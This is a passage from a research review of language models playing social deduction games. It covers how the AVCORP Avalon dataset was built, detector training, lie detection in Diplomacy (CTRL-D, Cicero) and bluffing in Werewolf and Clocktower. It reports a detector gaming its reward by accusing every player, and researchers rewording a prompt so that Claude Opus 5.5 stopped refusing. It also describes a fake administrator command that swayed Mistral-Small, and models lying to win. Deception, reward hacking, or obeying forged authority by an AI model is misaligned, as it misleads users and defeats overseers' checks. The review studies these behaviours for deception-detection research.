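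It is hard to tell from a game's results whether a model has reasoned this way. Mittal (2026) argues in *Triadic Werewolf* that in games with two sides, every cue points towards one hidden side. A model that knows what guilty players tend to say can therefore score well without thinking about their incentives. Mittal adds a Jester to Werewolf. In most games with this role, the Jester wins if the others vote him out, so he wants to look guilty. When a player behaves like a careless werewolf, the others then have to consider whether he is the Jester trying to get caught.

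Outside these games, the best models do well on simpler tests of reasoning about what others believe. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) covers 28 models released since May 2024. Its test resembles the classic false-belief task, in which someone believes something the test-taker knows to be wrong, but models must choose an action instead of describing the belief. When models had to answer without reasoning first, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. Some recent ones reached human level on the tasks about other minds but failed a task about their own knowledge. With reasoning allowed, the best models scored almost perfectly on every task.

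An Avalon player has to work out four people's roles at once, when some of them are lying and their playing styles differ. Silence from a usually talkative player may mean they are hiding something, but it probably reveals little about someone who is always quiet. *InMind* (2025) treats accounting for these differences as a separate skill, and uses Avalon to test whether models can capture one person's style of reasoning and apply it in new situations.

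### How *AVCORP* was built

Saad and colleagues built *AVCORP* to train and test models on this process, from mission results to second-order beliefs. It contains 1,000 rounds from 250 synthetic five-player Avalon games. The games have no special roles such as Merlin. One Good player, the Investigator, has to name the two Evil players. Every player speaks once per round, for a total of 5,000 utterances.

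Software assigned the roles in these games and decided which missions would fail, then chose leaders, teams and votes by fixed rules. Every proposed team was approved. Language models wrote the discussion afterwards, so nothing a player said could change who went on a mission or who won.

For each utterance by the other four players, the writing model received one of 37 tactics to use. A grid sorts the tactics by how the speaker treats the truth and what the speaker is trying to do:

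| Treatment of the truth | Cooperative | Defensive | Opportunistic | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Evidence sharing | Self-justification | Weaponized candour | Misleading emphasis |
| Framing | Strategic uncertainty | Half-truths | Cherry-picking | Strategic omission |
| Careless | Over-explaining | Vague filler | Technobabble | Confusion tactics |
| Counterfactual | Honest mistake | Deflection | Reverse accusations | Gaslighting |

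The table shows one example from each cell. Only Good players can use cooperative tactics, only Evil players can use opportunistic and adversarial tactics, and both sides can use defensive tactics. Each player also has a fixed skill level, so an unskilled Evil player contradicts himself, while a skilled one lies subtly.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a version of nearly every discussion, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose between them and corrected mistakes. GPT-5.4 then wrote the Investigator's reasoning for each round without seeing the roles. For each other player, the reasoning gives the best explanation of their behaviour if they are Good, the best explanation if they are Evil, a suspicion level from minimal to extreme, and a first-order belief. For players under strong or extreme suspicion, it also gives a second-order belief. It ends with what the Investigator says to the group and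 a list of suspects.

In one example, a Good player accuses one of the Evil players after a two-person mission fails. The accused player deflects, while the other Evil player says he would make a good leader. The Investigator infers that the accused player hopes the uncertainty will delay an accusation.

That inference may be right, but nothing in the dataset confirms it. The model that wrote the Evil player's line had a tactic to follow, but it didn't record what the player hoped the Investigator would believe. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the traces, it checked that second-order beliefs appeared for strongly suspected players and no others, but not whether those beliefs were accurate.

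### What the missions settle and what is left for talk

For each game, Saad and colleagues counted the Evil pairs consistent with the mission results, given that the Investigator is Good. The last column shows how many games the finished reasoning traces got right at the end, by exact match.

| Pairs still possible | Games | Expected right by guessing among them | Right in the traces |
|---|---|---|---|
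| 1 | 12 | 12.0 | 12 |
| 2 | 37 | 18.5 | 37 |
| 3 | 66 | 22.0 | 63 |
| 4 | 56 | 14.0 | 53 |
| 5 | 35 | 7.0 | 29 |
| 6 | 44 | 7.3 | 39 |
| All | 250 | 80.8 | 233 |

Mission results alone narrow the possibilities to one pair in only 12 of the 250 games, and in 44 games they rule out no pairs. Guessing among the pairs that remain would be right in about 81 games (32%), compared with 233 (93%) for the traces.

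Saad and colleagues attribute the difference to the dialogue, which must explain some of it, but they overstate the case. The traces also draw on who proposed each team and who voted against it, which the guesser ignores. For each round, GPT-5.4 wrote two candidate traces and the judge chose one. In 79% of rounds both traces met every criterion, and the judge had been given the roles and told to prefer the trace closer to the truth. This may have raised the traces' accuracy, although two human annotators who didn't know the roles agreed with the judge on 96 and 97 of 100 pairs.

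The dialogue also reveals more about a speaker's side than real talk would. About 86% of the utterances use a tactic that only one side is allowed to use, so a reader who could recognize the tactic would usually know the speaker's side without working out whether anything was false. In real Avalon, Good players can also use some of the tactics reserved here for Evil, such as when Merlin cherry-picks evidence to give a respectable reason for distrusting someone. Most of the Evil players' tactics involve no outright falsehood. The most common are misframing (337 uses), cherry-picking (211) and misleading emphasis (205), while hard lies, gaslighting and bold falsehoods add up to 56. This fits the earlier finding from Among Us that models mostly mislead by hedging.

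The voting rule gives away roles too. Players on a proposed team always vote for it. Evil players outside the team vote against it 20% of the time if everyone on it is Good, and never if it includes their partner. Good players outside the team vote against it only when its members have built up enough suspicion, which can't happen before the third mission. Taken as written, this has two odd consequences:

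- Anyone who votes against a team that then fails its mission must be Good, because an Evil player would not have opposed a team with an Evil member.
- Anyone who votes against the first or second team must be Evil, and everyone on that team must be Good.

A person who knew these rules could solve some games from a single vote. A model trained on hundreds of the games might learn the pattern, but a model that learned Avalon only from other sources would have no basis for predicting it.

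### Scores on 25 games

Saad and colleagues set aside 25 games for testing and used the other 225 to train versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows how many of the 25 games each model got right at the end. The 95% Wilson intervals are calculated from these counts.

| Model | Games right, of 25 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained Qwen3-8B | 18 | 72% | 52–86% |
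| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 72% | 52–86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 | 64% | 45–80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 56% | 37–73% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 48% | 30–67% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B, asked to name tactics | 12 | 48% | 30–67% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B, not asked to | 6 | 24% | 11–43% |

Random guessing would get about four games right. All four frontier models clearly beat that, but 25 games are too few to rank them, and even the best and worst of the four have overlapping intervals. Because every model was tested on the same games, comparing them game by game would separate them somewhat better than these intervals do.

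Claude Opus 5.5 also received a slightly different prompt. It initially refused to continue in 16 of the 25 games, and Anthropic's software attributed the refusals to attempts to extract the model's reasoning. For this model only, Saad and colleagues replaced phrases such as "reasoning trace" with words like "report", and it then answered every round.

The frontier models did worse in longer games, even though longer games produce more evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of the 10 games that ended after three missions, but in only 4 of the 10 that lasted five. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 9 to 6. The best trained detector rose from 7 to 8.

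The prompt probably explains part of this. It included only the record of the last three rounds and the model's own reasoning from the previous two. By the fifth mission, a model could no longer see who had gone on the first two missions, or whether those missions had failed, unless its own notes preserved the information. It also could not check the record to correct an early misreading. The traces that Saad and colleagues used as the standard drew on the full record and were right in all 10 five-mission games. The trained detector was trained on the shortened prompts, and it may also have learned the voting pattern, which becomes more useful from the third mission on. The frontier models' scores therefore reflect how well they work from incomplete notes as much as how well they read deceptive talk.

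### Training the detector

Training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the reasoning traces of the 225 games. Then, in a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, it wrote 16 answers to each prompt, software scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Some versions learned only the reasoning traces, while others also learned to name each player's tactic.

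The first set of rewards worked badly. It gave points for five things:

- valid formatting
- explaining each player's behaviour both as Good and as Evil
- giving every player a suspicion level, with extra credit for high suspicion of Evil players
- reserving second-order beliefs for strong suspects
- the F1 score of the final list of suspects

A model could get full marks on the second and third rewards without working out who is Evil, by filling in every field and naming every player as a suspect. F1 also rewards hedging. Suppose A is certainly Evil, and C and D are equally likely to be the partner. Naming A and C gives an F1 of 1 if the guess is right and 0.5 if it is wrong, or 0.75 on average. Naming all three guarantees 0.8. After reinforcement learning with these rewards, the version trained only on traces named about three suspects per round, although every game has two Evil players.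 The share of games in which it named exactly the right pair fell slightly, from 36% to 33%.

Saad and colleagues then replaced two of the rewards. One new reward scored whether the model correctly called each player Good or Evil, and the other scored whether it suspected the Evil players more than the Good ones, so the model could no longer earn full marks by suspecting everyone equally. Under these rewards, reinforcement learning raised exact matches for the trace version from 39% to 64%, averaged over three training runs that ranged from 60% to 68%. The version that also named tactics rose from 48% to 72%, making it the best detector in the table, but its result comes from a single run.

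Every version learned to write second-order beliefs, and none was trained on the same traces without them, so the results don't show whether those beliefs help. During training, the prompts also included the correct reasoning from the two previous rounds, which often reveals the answer. Copying the previous round's list of suspects from that reasoning gets 18 of the 25 test games right, as many as the best detector. Saad and colleagues avoided this problem in the main test by giving each detector its own earlier reasoning, but that was less reliable than the reasoning the detectors had been given in training.

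Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, also found that performance depends on what training rewards. When they rewarded small open models only for winning, the average reward in Avalon rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, and in Werewolf it peaked at 0.88 before falling to 0.38. When they rewarded correct guesses about hidden roles, the models improved more steadily. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in judging whether each Avalon player was Good or Evil rose from about 55% to 78%.

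In a five-player game, calling everyone Good is right 60% of the time, so the model may have started with no skill. Those figures were also measured during training, so they are weaker evidence than a test on separate games. Early in training, the same model's accuracy was about 58% on the first mission, 48% on the second and 41% on the third, so it got worse as evidence accumulated. By the end of training, the figures were 71%, 85% and 80%. Accuracy improved most on the third mission, where there was the most evidence to combine, which suggests that the model had learned to use the record, not just how often players are Evil.

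### From synthetic games to human ones

Saad and colleagues tested whether their detectors worked on human talk using Avalon-NLU, a set of 20 games that Stepputtis and colleagues released with their 2023 paper. Each game has six players: two ordinary Good players, Merlin, Percival, Morgana and the Assassin. Morgana and the Assassin are Evil. Percival is Good and knows that two particular players are Merlin and Morgana, but not which is which.

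In 2023, Stepputtis and colleagues examined whether a model could follow such a long conversation at all. They tried giving it the complete history, and also one round at a time with its role predictions from the round before. Like the *AVCORP* detectors, which pass their own notes forward, the second method risks carrying an early mistake into later rounds.

In the new test, an ordinary Good player served as the Investigator. With five candidates, random guessing would get 2 of the 20 games right. Saad and colleagues used two prompts. The short one included the rules, and the more detailed one added a fuller record of the game, advice on weighing evidence and the number of players to name. The table shows the average number of games right.

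| Qwen3-8B | Short prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.1 | 8.5 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 3.4 | 6.6 |

With the short prompt, training made almost no difference. With the detailed prompt, supervised fine-tuning helped, but reinforcement learning then removed most of the gain. Rewriting the prompt helped the untrained model more than either kind of training did. The detector that had scored 72% on synthetic games got 7 of the 20 human games right (35%), while the untrained model got 8 or 4, depending on whether it also had to name tactics. With so few games, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

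Saad and colleagues put more weight on the round-by-round improvement. Over all 82 rounds, with the detailed prompt, training raised F1 from 0.43–0.46 to 0.53–0.60. But a detector that accused all five candidates in every round would have 40% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 0.57, as good as most of the trained versions. The trained detectors had some ability to pick out Evil players, since their precision of 45% to 58% was above that 40%, but the untrained model reached 63% when it didn't have to name tactics. It named only 1.2 suspects per round, compared with 2.1 to 3.1 after training, so much of the higher F1 came from accusing more people.

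The detectors may have transferred poorly because the synthetic games differ from the human ones in several ways. Human players can reject a proposed team, which provides evidence that *AVCORP* lacks. Merlin and Percival know things that no Good player in the training games knew, and they have reasons to hide it. Unlike the players in *AVCORP*, the people in Avalon-NLU didn't choose what to say from a list of tactics for each side. Saad and colleagues also acknowledge that model-written dialogue may lack the hesitations, changes of subject and emotional cues of human deception. They tested only the Qwen detectors on the human games, so there is no human-game result to compare with Claude Opus 5.5's 18 out of 25.

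## Checking promises against interests in Diplomacy

A listener in Diplomacy has to judge each promise separately, using evidence that Avalon players lack. Everyone can see the whole board, so a careful player can estimate what the speaker would gain by breaking a promise.

Studies differ in whether they count lies or broken promises. England lies if it promises support while planning an attack, even if it later drops the attack. If it means the promise but then needs the unit to defend London, it breaks the promise without having lied. The orders show which promises were broken, but only the sender knows which messages were lies.

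### One alliance, from offer to attack

*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) describes an alliance between Germany and Austria that had lasted most of a game. Germany suggested that Austria move its armies east with German support so they could dismantle Turkey the following year. Germany would deal with England and France, and Austria would take Italy. Austria called it a perfect plan, said it was happy to follow through and thanked Germany. Austria then immediately invaded German territory. The German player was surprised and told Austria that he regretted its attack.

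Austria's reply gave Germany nothing to check. It made no claim about the past, and a sincere ally could have been just as cheerful. The plan was more informative, because it would keep Germany busy with England and France while Germany trusted Austria not to attack from behind. Before submitting orders, Germany could have asked how much it would lose if Austria attacked, and whether Austria would gain more from attacking than from going east.

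Bad answers to both questions would not have proved that Austria was lying. Neighbours can often gain by attacking each other, and a player who treated every opportunity as a planned betrayal would have no allies. Reading interests from the board also takes skill. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes professional players' games against Diplodocus, an AI system that plays a version of Diplomacy without messages. When Diplodocus played Germany, traditionally a land power, it built up a navy early. Most opponents playing France passed up a chance to attack because they didn't think a naval Germany threatened them.

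### Language before a betrayal

Niculae and colleagues studied whether a player's language reveals a coming betrayal while the alliance still looks healthy. They collected 249 games with 145,000 messages from two online platforms and inferred friendships from players' orders. Supporting another player's unit counted as a friendly act, while invading their territory or supporting their enemy counted as hostile. They defined a betrayal as the end of an established, mutual friendship through at least two hostile acts.

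"Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal" paired each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length at a similar stage of the game, and used only messages sent before the last friendly act. The eventual betrayers wrote more positively than players in the lasting friendships, and they used fewer words about future plans than their victims did. A simple classifier based on cues like these distinguished seasons in friendships that ended in betrayal from seasons in lasting ones with 57% accuracy, compared with 52% by chance.

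The researchers also tried to predict when a betrayal would happen. As it approached, betrayers became more positive but less polite, while victims became more polite and made more requests. A second classifier, built to identify the season just before the last friendly act, had an F1 of 0.31. Those seasons made up 14% of the data, so flagging every season would have scored 0.25.

Niculae and colleagues conclude that the classifiers picked up signals that skilled players had missed. That is true of these victims, but the comparison is unfair to players in general, because the dataset includes a betrayal only if the victim was still cooperating shortly before the attack. If a player sensed danger and struck first, the dataset would list that player as the betrayer. The researchers acknowledge that the way they built the dataset puts the human players' performance at chance.

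They also left board positions out of the classifiers because they were interested in language. Even the length of an alliance gave some indication of whether it would end. Friendships that had lasted two seasons had a 35% chance of ending, compared with 23% for those that had lasted ten or more.

### Messages labelled by sender and receiver

In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) collected more direct evidence of what players believed. In twelve games between people, senders marked whether each message was a lie, and receivers marked whether they thought it was one. In one example, Russia told Turkey that it would move an army from Ukraine to Galicia and asked for support. Turkey truthfully answered that it didn't mind helping, but Russia had marked its own message as a lie.

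*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts 842 lies among the dataset's 17,289 messages, or 4.9%, and sorts them by keyword. Of these lies, 286 mentioned moves, such as attacks and support, 28 feigned trust or loyalty, 27 gave false excuses, 24 withheld information and 459 fitted none of these groups. The groups add up to 824, so one of the counts is slightly off. With either total, only about a third of the lies mentioned moves, the kind a listener could most easily check against the board.

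Only about 5% of messages here are lies, so a player who believed every message would be right 95% of the time. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are lies, and a detector catches 25 of them but also flags 50 true messages. Its accuracy is 92.5%, lower than the trusting player's, even though the detector is clearly more useful. F1 is a more sensible measure because the detector scores 0.40 and the trusting player scores zero.

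*LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used these labels to compare people with models on 915 messages, all sent to or from the winner of one game. The table shows the F1 for lies and the macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 for lies and the F1 for true messages.

| | F1 for lies | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.093 | 0.206 |
| Human receivers | 0.247 | 0.556 |
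| Best model from Peskov and colleagues | 0.318 | 0.607 |

The receivers did much better than guessing, but they still missed many lies or raised many false alarms. Their macro-F1 is higher because it also counts true messages, which are common and easy to get right. The best model was a small neural network that was trained on labelled messages and took the earlier conversation into account.

The network's lead over people is uncertain. If lies were as common in this sample as in the whole dataset, only about 45 of the 915 messages were lies. When Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the same kind of network on a different sample of 1,000 messages, its F1 for lies was 0.207, lower than the human score here.

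### GPT-4 with its own feedback

Banerjee and colleagues ran most of their experiments in June 2023, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. They wanted to see whether language models could match the trained network without any training examples. Their method had three steps:

1. GPT-3 read the rules, the board and one conversation, then listed the messages it thought were lies and gave reasons.
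2. GPT-4 wrote feedback on that list, without seeing the senders' labels.
3. GPT-4 used the feedback to revise the list.

The revised lists had an F1 for lies 39% higher, in relative terms, than GPT-4 achieved when asked directly. The published percentages imply that F1 rose from about 0.22 to 0.30, slightly below the trained network's score.

GPT-4's feedback also led to better lists than feedback from three expert Diplomacy players, beating the best of them by 29%. Simply asking GPT-4 to try again explained little of the improvement, since replacing the feedback with the words "No feedback" gave a result close to GPT-3's first attempt. Feedback from other conversations made the result worse, and a second round of feedback did not help.

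But the models' input also included the orders that the players went on to submit. A player deciding whether to trust a promise can't see those orders, so GPT-4's 0.30, which was scored with hindsight, can't fairly be compared with the 0.25 of people who marked messages as they received them.

Hindsight could also lead GPT-4 to the right answer for a bad reason. In one conversation, France told England that Germany had offered to send a fleet from Holland to the North Sea if France withdrew from Munich. GPT-4 flagged this as a possible lie because the fleet had tried to go to Belgium instead. France had indeed marked the message as a lie, but Germany's later orders don't show what Germany had told France, especially since the supposed offer was conditional.

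### Estimating what each side would gain

Wongkamjan and colleagues built a detector, CTRL-D, that compares what a proposal would be worth to each side if the speaker kept it or broke it. They liken this to asking whether an offer sounds too good to be true. To estimate those values, they used the value function from Cicero, a Diplomacy program that Meta released in 2022, which combines a language model with a strategic planner. The value function estimates how well each player will do after a given set of orders.

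CTRL-D first translates a message into a structured list of the orders the speaker promises to give and the orders the listener should give in return. For example, Austria told another player that Germany was vulnerable and offered to support an attack on Kiel in exchange for support into Bulgaria. Austria marked the message as a lie and did not support the attack on Kiel.

The next step is to estimate the value of several possible outcomes. The values below are invented.

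| Listener's orders | Austria's orders | Value to listener | Value to Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the proposal | Keep the promise | 30 | 24 |
| Follow own plan | Keep the promise | 22 | not used |
| Follow the proposal | Break the promise | 15 | 28 |
| Follow own plan | Break the promise | not used | 20 |

CTRL-D calculates three differences from these values:

- **Bait** is what the listener gains by accepting, assuming that the promise is honest: 30 − 22 = 8.
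- **Switch** is what the listener loses if Austria breaks the promise after the listener accepts: 30 − 15 = 15.
- **Edge** is what Austria gains from the listener's cooperation while breaking its own side of the deal: 28 − 20 = 8.

If all three numbers are high, the offer is tempting, the listener would suffer if it were false, and a dishonest speaker would gain. A neural network then combines these numbers with a numerical summary of the message's wording from the language model BERT to predict whether the message is a lie.

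Austria's temptation to cheat is the difference between what it gets by breaking the deal (28) and by keeping it (24), but none of the three formulas includes the 24. If keeping the deal were worth 35 to Austria, it would do better not to cheat, yet Bait, Switch and Edge would stay the same. The temptation can affect the scores only indirectly, if the software chooses alternative orders for Austria because they would benefit Austria. The value function also works from orders and the board, so it can't directly count the trust that Austria would lose by cheating.

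### How well CTRL-D works

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested CTRL-D on 1,000 messages from the Peskov dataset, 80 of which were lies. They compared it with two methods using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. For a direct judgment, Llama received the message, the board and the orders that Cicero predicted the speaker would give, then predicted whether the speaker was being deceptive. For an alignment judgment, Llama checked each of Cicero's predicted orders against the conversation, and the software flagged the message if at least half of the orders did not match.

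| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% | 0.38 |
| CTRL-D with hand-corrected proposals | 96.0% | 30.0% | 0.46 |
| Llama, direct judgment | 9.5% | 55.1% | 0.16 |
| Llama, alignment judgment | 14.7% | 6.5% | 0.09 |
| Neural network from Peskov and colleagues | 26.3% | 17.1% | 0.21 |
| Flagging every message | 8.0% | 100% | 0.15 |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. With so few flags, the 95% interval for its precision runs from about 76% to 99%. Its accuracy was 93.8%, only slightly above the 92% from believing every message, so accuracy alone would greatly understate its advantage.

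When CTRL-D doesn't flag a message, the listener learns very little. Of the 980 messages it let pass, 61 (6.2%) were lies, compared with 8% in the whole sample. Wongkamjan and colleagues say they wanted high recall, so that the software would prompt players to question suspicious offers, but CTRL-D rarely flags messages, although the ones it flags are usually lies.

In 41 of the 61 misses, CTRL-D had no proposal to assess because the message was an excuse, a display of friendship or something else without specific orders. Austria's cheerful acceptance of the German plan would pose the same problem if the software looked at that message alone. When the researchers corrected the translations of the other 20 messages by hand, CTRL-D caught five of the lies and still missed 15.

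Its one false alarm was a truthful offer from Germany to Russia. Germany could have made a short-term gain by betraying Russia but kept its promise.

Llama's direct judgments were barely better than guessing. It labeled 455 messages deceptive, but 412 of them were true. It flagged 55% of the lies and 45% of the true messages, which gives an AUC of about 0.55, similar to the observers in *WOLF*. Llama put too much weight on Cicero's predictions. In one case, France truthfully said that it was supporting a fleet, and Cicero predicted that a French army would hold in Munich. Llama misread the predicted hold as an attack on Germany and concluded that France was contradicting itself. A player may have several sensible orders available, so a mismatch with one prediction is weak evidence of a lie.

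We can't tell from these results how a current frontier model would do, since Llama 3.1 8B was small even in 2025. It is also unclear how much the estimates of interest contributed. Wongkamjan and colleagues did not report results for the same classifier without Bait, Switch and Edge. CTRL-D was also trained on labelled messages from the same twelve games as the test messages, so the part that processes the wording could have learned how particular players lie. The improvement from correcting the proposals suggests that the estimates matter, but it came from detecting only five more lies.

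A second test used messages from Meta's collection of 40,000 online games, whose players include Cicero as well as people. Nobody had labelled the lies, so human reviewers checked the flagged messages against the orders that followed. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages, and the reviewers agreed with 72.7% of its flags. Llama's alignment judgments flagged 6.6%, and the reviewers agreed with 28.2% of those flags. Its direct judgments flagged 41.3%, too many for the reviewers to check.

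The reviewers looked for broken promises, so they may have counted players as liars who were sincere but later changed their minds. They also did not search the unflagged messages for lies, so CTRL-D's recall is unknown. If 5% of the messages were deceptive, as in the Peskov dataset, CTRL-D would have caught about 20% of them, roughly the same as in the first test.

### Cicero's games with people

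Cicero also played 24 games against people as a full participant in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024). People filled 69 of the 168 seats and Cicero filled the rest. Everyone knew that some opponents were bots, but not which ones. Players had ten minutes to negotiate each turn. People labelled the messages they sent and received, as in the Peskov dataset, but the definition of a lie was somewhat broader and could include hedging about alliances.

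Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. The people marked 318 of their 7,395 messages as lies, 273 of them to Cicero and 45 to other people. The paper gives these as 3.7% and 0.6%, but it divides both numbers by all the messages that people sent. Dividing by the number of messages sent to each kind of recipient, which the paper also reports, shows that people lied in 5.3% of their messages to Cicero and 2.0% of those to one another. That makes lies to Cicero about 2.7 times as frequent, rather than the six times implied by the paper's percentages. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people expected Cicero not to hold a grudge.

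People were bad at recognizing one another's lies. They suspected 162 of the 2,276 messages they received from other people, but those included only five of the 45 lies. Their recall was 11% and their precision 3%, for an F1 of about 0.05. If they had picked 162 messages at random, they would have caught about three lies.

This score is far below the 0.247 that receivers scored in the Peskov sample. Lies were rarer in these games, the players had less time, and many of the lies were told to bots. With only 45 lies between people, a few more correct guesses would also change the score considerably.

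People marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Cicero couldn't label its own lies, so the researchers used software to compare promised moves with actual orders. This table shows how often Cicero and people broke their promises, according to the software.

| Sender and receiver | Broken promises | Messages | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 35 | 2,276 | 1.5% |
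| Person to Cicero | 63 | 5,151 | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 53 | 6,960 | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 77 | 13,319 | 0.6% |

By this measure, people had less reason to suspect Cicero than to suspect each other. But the measure is rough, as only 51% of the broken promises it reported were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. It also misses betrayals when no specific move was promised. In one game, a human playing Italy agreed to an alliance with Cicero, which was playing Turkey, and then deceived it, but the software had no promised order to compare with Italy's moves.

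Some of the suspicion of Cicero may also have been justified by its omissions. Meta trained Cicero not to state false plans, but according to *AI Finds A Way*, it sometimes withheld messages or information when an honest answer would have hurt its position. People became good at identifying the bots, so they may have distrusted Cicero's messages partly because they came from a machine.

None of this measures whether Cicero recognized human lies, and the closest result measures how often people persuaded it. Before each negotiation, the researchers recorded the orders each player intended to give. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the listener then added a suggested order that was not in the original plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of attempts to persuade other people, but only 8.6% of attempts to persuade Cicero.

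Cicero may have been harder to persuade because it relied mainly on the board. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, the best form of communication added only about 0.2 supply centres to a player's total, with an uncertainty range that included zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. A player who largely ignores messages will be hard to mislead, but will also turn down honest offers.

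### Tests of newer models

Newer language models can play Diplomacy with full negotiation and no special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software for this and includes one experiment that partly tests resistance to lies. The researchers set up a position in which every other country regarded Turkey as an enemy, then gave Turkey one round of negotiation to improve its relations by a method they assigned. Various models played Turkey, while Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, played all the other countries.

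Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey Turkey succeeded about as often as the best ordinary method and changed relations more than twice as much.

This shows that lies could improve a small model's stated attitude towards another player. The researchers counted changes in labels such as "Enemy" and "Neutral", not orders, so the result doesn't show whether Mistral-Small believed a particular promise or acted on it.

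Duffy and colleagues also measured how reliably four models kept their word, but this measures the speaker's behavior rather than lie detection. They found that OpenAI's o3 scored only slightly higher than another model, Kimi-K2, with negotiation but was clearly ahead without it. They suggest that good relations may have made o3 reluctant to attack its allies. If so, an interest-based detector that expects every player to take a profitable opportunity would wrongly suspect o3.

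*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models negotiate, including how often they build rapport or discuss moves, but did not test lie detection. None of these studies measures how often a current model trusts a false promise in Diplomacy with full negotiation, and no other published test seems to either.

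A researcher could test whether a model checks promises against interests using the software from Duffy and colleagues, which can replay a single turn many times with about an eightieth of the tokens that full games would need. A neighbour could make the same promise in every replay, while the researcher moves a unit or two so that betrayal would benefit the neighbour in only some of them. The model's orders would then show whether it guards the border when the neighbour has a reason to attack.

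## Turning suspicion into votes under bluffing and group pressure

A Werewolf player who has spotted a liar still needs enough other votes to exile him. To get them, the player has to accuse the liar in public, answer his counter-accusation and win over people who have no particular reason to trust either of them. In Diplomacy, a player who doubts a promise can guard the border without telling anyone.

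### False claims to a role

In 2025 the French startup Foaster.ai ran Werewolf games in which one language model played both wolves and another played all four loyal players. The loyal side includes a Seer and a Witch, who has one potion to save the wolves' victim and one to kill someone. The players elect a mayor, who breaks ties. The models wrote down private reasoning as they played, so readers can compare their votes with the information they had.

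In one game the Seer, played by gpt-oss-120b, correctly named a wolf played by Grok 4. The wolf replied that he was the real Seer and had found her to be a wolf. His partner backed him, and the only other loyal player voted with them to exile her. Like the villager in Mini-Mafia, that player had heard two contradictory stories and had no evidence of their own. The wolf had little to lose by lying, because he would almost certainly have been exiled if nobody had disputed the Seer's report.

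In another game, the Witch, played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted a claim that she knew was false. She was left with two wolves and a villager. One wolf thanked her for saving him the night before, and she publicly confirmed his story even though she had saved someone else. Treating him as loyal, she validly deduced that the other two players must be the wolves, and the village exiled an innocent player.

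A Witch played by Qwen3 handled a similar lie much better. When a wolf claimed to be the Witch, she kept quiet, let the village exile the other wolf, and used her killing potion on the impostor that night. She could do this without persuading anyone, but most players can only act through the vote.

Clocktower makes false claims safer because many of its roles are absent from any given game. The Demon, who leads the Evil team, learns three Good roles that nobody holds. If he claims one, no real holder will contradict him, so the lack of a rival claim is weak evidence that he is honest.

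### Sacrificing an accomplice

*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes a Clocktower game in which GPT-6 Astra played the whole Evil team and Claude Opus 5.5 played the whole Good team. Harper, the Demon, claimed to be the Investigator, a Good role that learns who might be Evil. One of his accomplices, Alex, was the Baron, whose power does not depend on staying alive. Alex privately suggested that Harper accuse him, and called himself "expendable".

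Harper accused Alex, and the town executed him. The real Undertaker, a Good player who learns the role of whoever the town executes, then announced that Alex had been the Baron and concluded that Harper's information was real. Harper became the most trusted player in the game and kept killing Good players at night until Evil won.

The Undertaker had confirmed that Alex was Evil. The town took this as proof that Harper, who had accused Alex, was Good. That doesn't follow, because the Demon also knows who is Evil and could have made the same accusation. The more often a deceiver would make a correct accusation, the less it should raise trust.

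Suppose a listener thinks a player claiming to be the Investigator is 60% likely to be Good, and expects a Good claimant's accusation to be right 80% of the time. The chance that the claimant is Good and the accusation is right is then 48%. The table shows what the listener should believe after the accusation, depending on how willing an Evil claimant is to sacrifice an accomplice. All percentages are illustrative.

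| Chance that an Evil claimant names an accomplice | Good claimant, correct accusation | Evil claimant, correct accusation | Chance that the claimant is Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48% | 2% | 96% |
| 40% | 48% | 16% | 75% |
| 80% | 48% | 32% | 60% |
| 95% | 48% | 38% | 56% |

A correct accusation is close to proof that the accuser is honest if deceivers almost never accuse each other. It is no evidence either way if deceivers accuse each other as often as honest players accuse correctly, and it is slight evidence against the accuser if deceivers do so more often.

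A listener can estimate that willingness by asking how much the sacrifice hurt the team. The Baron had little left to contribute, so his team lost little when he died. Foaster's games had only two wolves, so betraying one meant losing half the team, unless the village was going to exile him anyway. In one game, a wolf played by Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that her vote couldn't save her partner and that joining the majority would protect her cover. A late vote against a doomed player is therefore much weaker evidence of loyalty to the village than being the first to accuse him.

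Some models notice when a wolf votes against a teammate to look innocent. Grok 4, playing the Witch, had to judge a player who had voted to exile a confirmed wolf. It recalled that the two had earlier voted for each other for mayor, treated the exile vote as cover, and poisoned the player. He was the last wolf, so the village won.

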